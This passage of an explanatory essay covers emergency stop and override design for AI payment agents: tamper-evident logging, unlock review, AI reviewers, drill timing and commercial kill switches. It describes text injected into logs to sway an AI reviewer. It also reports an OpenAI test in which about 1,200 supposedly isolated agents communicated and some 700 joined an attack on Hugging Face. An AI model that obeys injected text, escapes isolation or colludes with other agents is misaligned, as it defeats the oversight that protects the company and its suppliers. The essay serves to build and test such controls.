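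Every employee counted in the trial had snooped, whereas most people who use an emergency unlock probably have a good reason. An accusing email might make them hesitate next time, as the log already does for some Norwegian health workers. The payment company should therefore send a neutral message after every unlock, stating which supplier's details the clerk opened and when, and that the finance director will check the change in the morning. It should include a number to call if the clerk didn't do it. The message would show a dishonest clerk that unlocks are checked, and would let a clerk whose key has been stolen find out the same day.

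### What to log, and where

Hovind's instructions are a useful starting point for the log's contents. The hospital's log must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the user did. It records the employee's name, role and department, the patient, the document, the time, whether the employee read, printed or changed anything, and whether an exception was involved. For its systematic checks, the hospital adds the employee's job history and the patient's history of stays.

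For each unlock, the payment company should record the signed command, the two approvers, the reason, and the old and new account numbers. It should also keep the facts it uses to group unlocks by cause, since the clerk doesn't control those facts. It should add later payments to the new account to the same entry, because an account change that seemed harmless may look different if $80,000 leaves the next day.

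The log should record more about an agent's actions than about a person's. A reviewer can check a clerk's account against other people's memories, but an agent's account of itself may be only a fluent justification. The log should identify the copy of the agent, the version of the model, its instructions and the documents it had read, along with every request it made and the gateway's response, including refusals. The payment agents have no permission to edit bank details, so an attempt by one to do so needs investigating even though nothing changed.

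The gateway should write these entries and send them at once to the separate monitoring computer, which the agents can't alter. That computer should accept new entries but no changes to old ones. An agent's notes on its own work can go in a separate file for a reviewer to compare with the gateway's entries.

This still leaves the people who administer the monitoring computer. The company can make their tampering visible by linking the entries together.

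1. For each new entry, the computer calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the text it comes from.
2. It calculates the hash from the new entry combined with the hash of the entry before. Changing entry 400 therefore changes the hash of entry 401, and so on to the end.
3. Every evening, it sends the latest hash to the company's outside accountant.

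An administrator who rewrites an old entry can recalculate all the later hashes, but can't change the ones the accountant already has. The method doesn't reveal events that were never logged, so the company also needs to compare the log with the bank's own list of payments.

Hovind's hospital keeps its logs of record views for at least 24 months. That would suit the payment company too, since some frauds are discovered only in the annual accounts. Because a log this detailed also reveals a lot about the staff, the company should limit access to it as the hospital does, to a log controller and others with a specific role in checking logs.

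### Who reviews an unlock, and by when

A dishonest insider can give a convincing reason for using the override, so the reviewer has to check the facts independently. For a change of bank details, that usually means phoning the supplier on a number from an old invoice. After a faulty import, software can compare the corrected account numbers with those on the last paid invoices, so the reviewer only has to phone suppliers whose numbers still differ.

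The reviewer should not be one of the five people who can approve an unlock. Two approvers who conspire can produce both signatures the gateway requires, and the reviewer may be the first honest person to see the change. In the payment company, the finance director would suit this job if they aren't an approver.

A finance director could also steal, or stop reading the records. The outside accountant can guard against both by repeating some of the reviews. Suppose there are 50 unlocks a month, or 150 a quarter, and the director has wrongly passed five of the 150. If the accountant rechecks 20 at random, the sample has about an even chance of including at least one of those five.

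Prompt review limits losses because the agents keep paying the new account until someone finds the change. Suppose a dishonest clerk, helped by a careless approver, redirects payments meant for a supplier that bills $10,000 a working day. The company loses up to $10,000 if the director finds the change the next morning, but could lose about $210,000 if the director reads the log once a month.

| | After a stop | After an unlock |
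|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | The engineer in charge of the agents | The finance director |
| Main question | What was wrong with the agents? | Does the new account belong to the supplier? |
| Deadline | Fault check before the restart, the rest within a week | The next working morning |
| If the clerk doesn't explain | The engineer works from the log | The clerk's unlock key stops working after one working day |
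| If the reviewer does nothing | The agents stay stopped, and the chief executive gets an alert | The gateway holds further payments to the new account, and the chief executive gets an alert |
| Who hears about it | The whole accounts team | The clerk, both approvers and the supplier |

The rows about silence set consequences for a missed review, which the Australian agency lacked in 2019. The gateway should apply them automatically, because a busy manager can forget to chase a reply. Holding a supplier's payments is unpleasant for an honest supplier, but somebody will soon phone to complain, which draws attention to the missed review. The clerk should keep the unlock key when a director fails to reply, because the clerk isn't at fault. Even a clerk whose unlock key is withdrawn should keep the stop key.

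A clerk should write down the reason for using the override the same day, because even a short note made then is better evidence than a long explanation written three weeks later. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Podcasts* advise health workers to record why they couldn't get the patient's consent, since the patient or the agency may ask about it later.

Telling the supplier is probably the most effective check. The OAIC's *Emergency access to your My Health Record* explains that patients in Australia can find out who used emergency access to open their record, and can set up an email or text alert for it. But a patient who sees an unfamiliar name often can't tell whether that person had a reason to look. This may be why patient complaints in Oslo seldom led to findings. However, another Norwegian trust told the auditor general that every case of snooping it had uncovered began with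 a specific suspicion or a patient's tip. A supplier can judge much more easily because it knows whether it has changed banks. The company should send the notice to the contact details it held before the unlock, because a thief could have changed them along with the bank details.

If the review finds misuse, the director should tell the supplier, the bank and anyone the law requires. The company should decide in advance who will contact them. In Australia, most of the organisations that found misuse failed to report it, even though the law named the two bodies to tell.

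### Lenient with stops, strict with unlocks

The two reviews differ because hesitation costs the company far more before a stop than before an unlock. If fear of a strict review made clerks wait one extra minute before each stop, the company would lose $80,000 a year, as much as it would lose from 16 honest false alarms. Ten minutes of hesitation before each unlock, when the agents are already stopped, would cost only about $4,000 a year, a reasonable price for a review that deters theft.

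A lenient review still has to find out what happened. The engineer should ask the clerk, as a witness, what looked wrong, and then tell the whole team the cause. An emergency in which nobody pressed the button needs the same review.

The company shouldn't be lenient about repeated stops that a clerk can't explain. It should also investigate any stop that the key's holder denies making, because someone may have stolen the key.

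Every unlock should be checked, but without assuming that the clerk is guilty. Most reviews should end with a short message telling the clerk that the change was correct. Otherwise, clerks hear from the finance director only when something is wrong, and may become afraid to use the unlock even when the rules allow it. A clerk who reports an honest mistake should also face milder consequences than one who hides it. In Australia, even accidental use of emergency access counts as unauthorised and must be reported, which improves the statistics but gives nervous employees a reason to keep quiet.

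### What AI reviewers would need to show

An AI reviewer, meaning a model that reads the log and judges whether each use was justified, could get through far more entries than any person. Whether that helps depends on how many entries there are.

Reviewing the payment company's 600 unlocks a year takes the finance director 120 hours, at twelve minutes each. Suppose two of them are improper, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of improper unlocks while wrongly flagging 5% of proper ones. If the director read only the flagged cases, there would be about 32 a year, saving roughly 114 hours. But the director would miss an average of one improper unlock every five years, which could cost $5 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the director's time costs more than about $8,800 an hour, so the director should keep reviewing all 600.

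The case for AI reviewers is much stronger when nobody would otherwise read the log, as with the 400,000 payments the agents make each month or the Norwegian hospitals' 54,096 exceptions. The rate of false alarms matters most in these cases. If the AI wrongly flagged 5% of the exceptions, people would have to check about 2,700 cases a month. At fifteen minutes each, that would take four full-time staff. At 0.1%, there would be 54 cases, or less than two days' work.

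Before relying on an AI reviewer, a company should measure how many improper uses it misses. It can have people who understand fraud invent improper cases and mix them into a copy of the log. A reviewer that catches all 50 invented cases could still be missing up to about 6% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. Thieves may also use tricks that the invented cases don't cover, so a person should regularly check a random sample of the entries that the AI reviewer passed.

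The reviewer also has to resist persuasion. A log contains text from clerks, agents and invoices, and any of it might include a claim such as "the finance director has already cleared this change". The company can test the reviewer by submitting the same improper cases with and without such claims. If the verdicts change, the reviewer should see only account numbers, times and other facts from the company's own systems.

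An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agents may make the same mistakes. Suppose the agents accept one forged invoice in ten and the reviewer misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one forged invoice in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same forgeries, one in ten gets past both and the reviewer catches none of the forgeries the agents accepted. Using a model from another developer may help, but the company should test the reviewer on cases the agents got wrong and repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

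Even a reviewer that passes these tests should only be able to raise concerns. It can hold a payment or send a case to the finance director, so a mistake causes some delay. If it could also close cases or release held payments, anyone who learned how to fool it could use it to approve their own theft.

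## Testing that the override works

A stop button that has failed looks the same as one that works until somebody presses it. A drill lets the payment company find out whether its button works before an emergency is costing it $20,000 a minute. The company can also time the stop during the drill, since a working button may still be too slow.

### Timing each part of a stop

Stop time has five parts: detection, decision, authentication, delivery of the command, and the draining of payments already under way. The company should time each separately, because engineers can't tell from the total alone what to fix.

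To do this safely, the company can set up test suppliers whose bank accounts it owns. An engineer scrambles the suppliers' account numbers, so the agents pay the wrong account but the company keeps the money. The clerk on duty shouldn't know about the drill, because someone expecting a fault will notice it almost at once. The drill may overstate the detection time, because a few dozen wrong payments are harder to spot than a large number of them. All the times should come from the monitoring computer, because if two machines' clocks differ by twenty seconds, a command can appear to arrive before anyone sent it.

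The table gives invented results from 20 drills. Timing starts when the first wrong payment is sent to the bank, and each part starts when the one above it ends.

| Part | Ends when | Typical time | Slowest time | Why the slowest was slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The clerk sees the wrong account numbers | 3 minutes | 22 minutes | The alert went to someone at lunch |
| Decision | The clerk presses the button | 90 seconds | 6 minutes | The clerk phoned a manager first |
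| Authentication | The clerk's device sends the signed command | 30 seconds | 4 minutes | The code service was slow but not down, so the single-tap fallback never started |
| Delivery | The gateway refuses a payment | 1 second | 1 minute | The connection was down, and payments stopped only when the credential expired |
| Draining | The last wrong payment leaves the queue | 1 second | 3 minutes | The gateway closed but the queue didn't freeze |

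A typical stop takes about five minutes and costs $100,000. Detecting the problem and deciding to stop the agent take four and a half of those minutes, so even an instant second factor would save only $10,000, while a better alarm could save several times as much.

The slowest times add up to 36 minutes, during which the agent could pay out $720,000. Five unrelated delays would rarely coincide, but one network fault could hold up the alert, slow the code service and cut the connection to the gateway. Suppose 18 of the 20 drills take five minutes and the other two take 36. The average is about eight minutes, but each of the two slow stops would have emptied the company's payment account if it held $600,000.

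If the company runs twenty drills, there is about a 36% chance that none of them falls among the slowest 5% of stops. It would need 59 drills to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. It should therefore set a maximum stopping time, say ten minutes, and investigate every drill that exceeds it, even if the average is good.

### Proof testing

Oil platforms and chemical plants have long had this problem with emergency shutdown valves, which can seize up without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore run proof tests, operating the valves on a schedule to expose hidden faults and then repairing whatever has failed.

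Suppose a device fails unnoticed *r* times a year on average and engineers test it every *T* years. A failure can happen at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, or *T*/2 years. The device is out of order for about *rT*/2 of the time, which is also the average chance that it won't work when somebody needs it. If it fails once every ten years (*r* = 0.1), that chance is 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests.

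The international safety standard IEC 61508 requires engineers to estimate this average for safety functions that are needed no more than once a year, as Brissaud and Oliveira (2015) explain in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*. Their version of the formula adds the repair time to *T*/2. With monthly tests, the average rises from about 0.4% to 0.6% if each repair takes a week. The risk also grows between tests, and with yearly tests it is nearly 10% on the day before the next one.

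The company has four emergencies a year, so its stop falls outside that definition, and the formula overstates the benefit of testing. It counts several failed stops from one hidden fault, but the company would repair the fault after the first. Suppose a failed stop allows 15 more minutes of wrong payments, which cost $300,000. Moving from yearly to monthly tests would then save about $18,000 a year, rather than the $55,000 the formula gives. If each test costs $1,000 in delayed payments and staff time, the 11 extra tests cost $11,000, so monthly testing is still worthwhile.

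### Where software breaks the formula

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which suits parts that fail at random but not software. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) point out in their handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, that a software fault is present from the moment someone writes the faulty code until a test or a real failure reveals it. An update to the gateway on the 2nd of the month could disable the stop unnoticed until a test on the 30th. The company should therefore test the stop monthly and after every change to the gateway, the agents or the payment service.

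The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. Hauge and colleagues describe a valve that closes in tests but can't close against the pressure of a real emergency, and a gas detector that passes with its main port blocked because engineers feed the test gas through a special port. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, adds that engineers can't test some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, without destroying them. The payment company would make a similar mistake if it tested the stop on two idle agents and assumed it would work on 40 busy ones.

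Testing more often doesn't reveal faults that the test can't detect. Suppose monthly tests can find 90% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until a real emergency. Over eight years, the period in Brissaud and Oliveira's worked example, the override's average chance of failure would be about 4.4% if no emergency exposed the hidden faults. That is ten times the figure for a monthly test that finds every fault, and almost as high as the figure for the same test done once a year. The company would gain more from one realistic drill than from many extra easy ones.

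Backups are also less useful when they share software. In one of Brissaud and Oliveira's cases, adding a second channel that could do the job alone cut the chance of failure from 0.74% to 0.04%. In another, with less reliable parts, weaker tests and more faults that hit both channels at once, a second channel cut it only from 12.4% to 2.8%. Two gateways running the same program share every bug in it, so the second protects the company from a machine failure but not from a programming error.

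A test can cause a later failure. Hauge and colleagues mention detectors that someone left in override after a test, which prevents them from triggering a shutdown. At the payment company, an engineer might silence the alarm for a drill and forget to turn it back on. Every drill should end with somebody confirming that the alarm, the limits and the ordinary credentials are working again.

The company should also be wary of a supplier's figure for *r*. Hauge and colleagues complain that manufacturers often predict failure rates a tenth or less of what operators have seen in practice, partly because the predictions leave out mistakes in operation.

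### What clean drills prove

If the stop fails with probability *p* in each independent drill, the chance of *n* successful drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* drills without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After thirty such drills, it can be confident only that the rate is below about 10%. At four emergencies a year, a 10% failure rate would mean a failed stop every two and a half years on average.

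A single failure in 30 drills would raise the 95% upper confidence limit on the override's failure rate to about 15%. The company should restart the count after repairing the fault, and after any large update, because the earlier drills tested a different system. Getting the limit below 1% would take 300 full drills without a failure, and few companies could complete that many before changing something important.

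The drills also have to be independent and resemble real emergencies. If one clerk presses the button 30 times on a quiet Tuesday, the software does the same thing each time and the clerk is expecting every press, so the results provide closer to one drill's worth of evidence than 30. Varying the clerk, the hour, the system load and the fault makes each drill more informative.

The company can test the machinery far more often than it can test the people. Every night, a program could stop payments to one test supplier, try to pay that supplier a dollar, and check that the gateway refuses. After ten months without a failure, the company would have about 300 successful tests of that part of the system. The program must not be able to lift the real stop, or anyone who took control of it could restart the agents without the two required approvals.

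### Five drills

For now, the company has to set its own pass marks. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in the US Congress on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. Whoever runs a drill should write down beforehand what counts as failure, because afterwards people can explain nearly any failure as a one-off.

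| Drill | How to run it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A stop during heavy load | Press the stop on the last working day of the month, with all 40 agents busy | Payments leave after the screen shows that they have stopped |
| A stop with the main login system down | Cut the clerk's device off from the login system | The clerk can't stop the agents, or the unlock skips a check |
| A false order from an impostor | A tester phones as the finance director and asks for an urgent unlock | Anyone approves it, or a clerk refuses but tells nobody |
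| A planted misuse | Two approvers change a test supplier's bank details without a good reason | The reviewer accepts the change or misses the deadline |
| A restart | Leave one wrong account number among those the two people check | They restart anyway, or the agents pay an invoice twice |

Running this drill under heavy load can reveal whether a stop command waits in line behind thousands of payment requests. The company should try it on a copy of the system before the real one, but with all 40 agents, because agents can behave differently in large numbers. *The Law of Stop* reports that in OpenAI's July 2026 test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A test with two agents might not have revealed this behavior.

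In the login drill, the clerk's physical key should work without the login system. Even if the stop works, the drill may fail because the approvers' phone numbers are in an online directory that nobody can open. A printed list would solve that. If the clerk can stop the agent only by fetching the emergency account's credentials from the safe, the company should count that as a failure too, since it adds minutes to every stop.

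In a test call, the impostor should ask for a restart as well as an unlock. A clerk who stops the agents on a false order hasn't necessarily failed, because a needless stop does little harm and the caller might have been right. But a clerk who turns the caller away without reporting the call leaves the impostor free to try a colleague. Everyone should know in advance that the company runs such tests and doesn't punish people who are fooled. Otherwise clerks may doubt calls about real emergencies. A prearranged phrase meaning "this is not a drill" helps, as long as it never replaces a signature.

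Only the outside accountant and the two approvers should know about the planted misuse. A reviewer who catches all four planted cases in a year could still be missing about half of such cases, so the accountant should plant more in a copy of the log. The reviewer should also ignore one case on purpose, to test whether the automatic consequences of a missed deadline take effect.

The company should drill the restart separately because starting up is itself dangerous, as Hauge and colleagues note of industrial plants. The two people should refuse to reopen the gateway until someone corrects the wrong number. After the restart, the company should check for helper agents that retry old payments and for invoices that a clerk has already paid by hand.

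### Carrying on while the agents are stopped

When the agents stop, their work has to be done another way or left undone. McEachran's article warns that organizations need a plan for any shutdown, and *The Law of Stop* calls for fallbacks that don't depend on AI. If the company has no fallback, its clerks will hesitate to press the button and its managers will rush the restart.

The agents pay 19,200 invoices in an eight-hour day. A clerk who needs two minutes for each can pay 240, so five clerks can pay 1,200, or about 6%. The company therefore has to decide in advance which invoices are urgent. These might include invoices from a haulier who won't unload until paid, the electricity company, and small suppliers who couldn't pay their own staff without the money. If 3% of the day's invoices are urgent, five clerks can pay them in just under four hours. Some of the remaining invoices will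 become urgent on the second day, so the company should work out how many days it can last without the agents and compare that with how long a restart takes.

The clerks need a printed or separately stored list of urgent suppliers and a way to pay them that doesn't use the scrambled records. They also need practice, because after a year of agents paying every invoice, they may forget how to use the bank's website. Paying invoices by hand for an hour every three months would keep them in practice and show whether two minutes is realistic.

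If clerks can pay any account by hand during a stop, a fraudster can avoid the gateway's checks by causing one. Clerks should therefore need a second approval to pay any account that doesn't match the stored copy of earlier payments. They should also enter each invoice's unique reference so that the agents don't pay the invoice twice.

Other software may depend on the agents in ways nobody has documented. A purchasing program might treat an unpaid invoice as disputed and cancel the next order. A drill that lasts a whole morning can reveal such dependencies, while a five-minute drill may end before the purchasing program runs. The gateway should notify these programs that payments have stopped, so they don't treat missing payments as decisions not to pay.

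A backup AI model is useful if the main model's supplier withdraws it, as happened in June 2026. But it doesn't help with scrambled bank details, and both models may run in the same data centre. The company should use the backup model to pay some test invoices every few months, because an update may change how it handles the same instructions.

When the agents restart, they will have a backlog. If they normally run at full speed for eight hours a day, they will need eight extra hours to clear one lost day. The company could run them for about an hour and a half longer each day for a week. Letting them work through the night would be quicker, but nobody would be watching them so soon after a fault.

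### Buying a kill switch

Companies can now buy part of such an override. On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike introduced an AI Kill Switch for Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring and controlling agents. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network, with every action recorded in an audit trail (announcement quoted in Slashdot, *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?*, 2026). Its product chief, AJ Shipley, told reporters that a person makes the decision and can either target an agent precisely or shut down all AI until it is safe to run again (Alspach, *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*, 2026).

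Not all of this was available at launch. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the first version could block an agent's access to its AI model through a connected gateway. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the machine itself "soon", but gave no date, and was still developing controls for cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers. CrowdStrike's (2026) own summary promises only quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

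Blocking the payment agents' model would prevent new decisions but might not stop payments. Queued payments could still go out, and a simple program that retries failed payments doesn't need a model. The company would still need its own payment gateway.

Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in comments quoted by Slashdot. The switch may not reverse messages already sent or transactions already begun. Kaushik added that its effectiveness depends on how quickly someone detects the problem, which environments it covers, and whether the attacker has also compromised the security system. Smith (2026) goes further in the opinion piece *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, calling the kill switch "dead" but saying that containment is not.

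That is too harsh for a company losing $20,000 a minute, which needs to stop the payments first. But Kaushik's point about detection fits the invented drills. The clerk took three minutes to see the fault and the command took one second to arrive, so a faster switch would hardly have reduced the loss.

Before relying on the product, a buyer should run the five drills on it with its own agents at its busiest hour. The buyer should also search its network for agents that staff have installed without telling anyone, since an agent that isn't connected to the gateway will keep running when an administrator blocks the rest.
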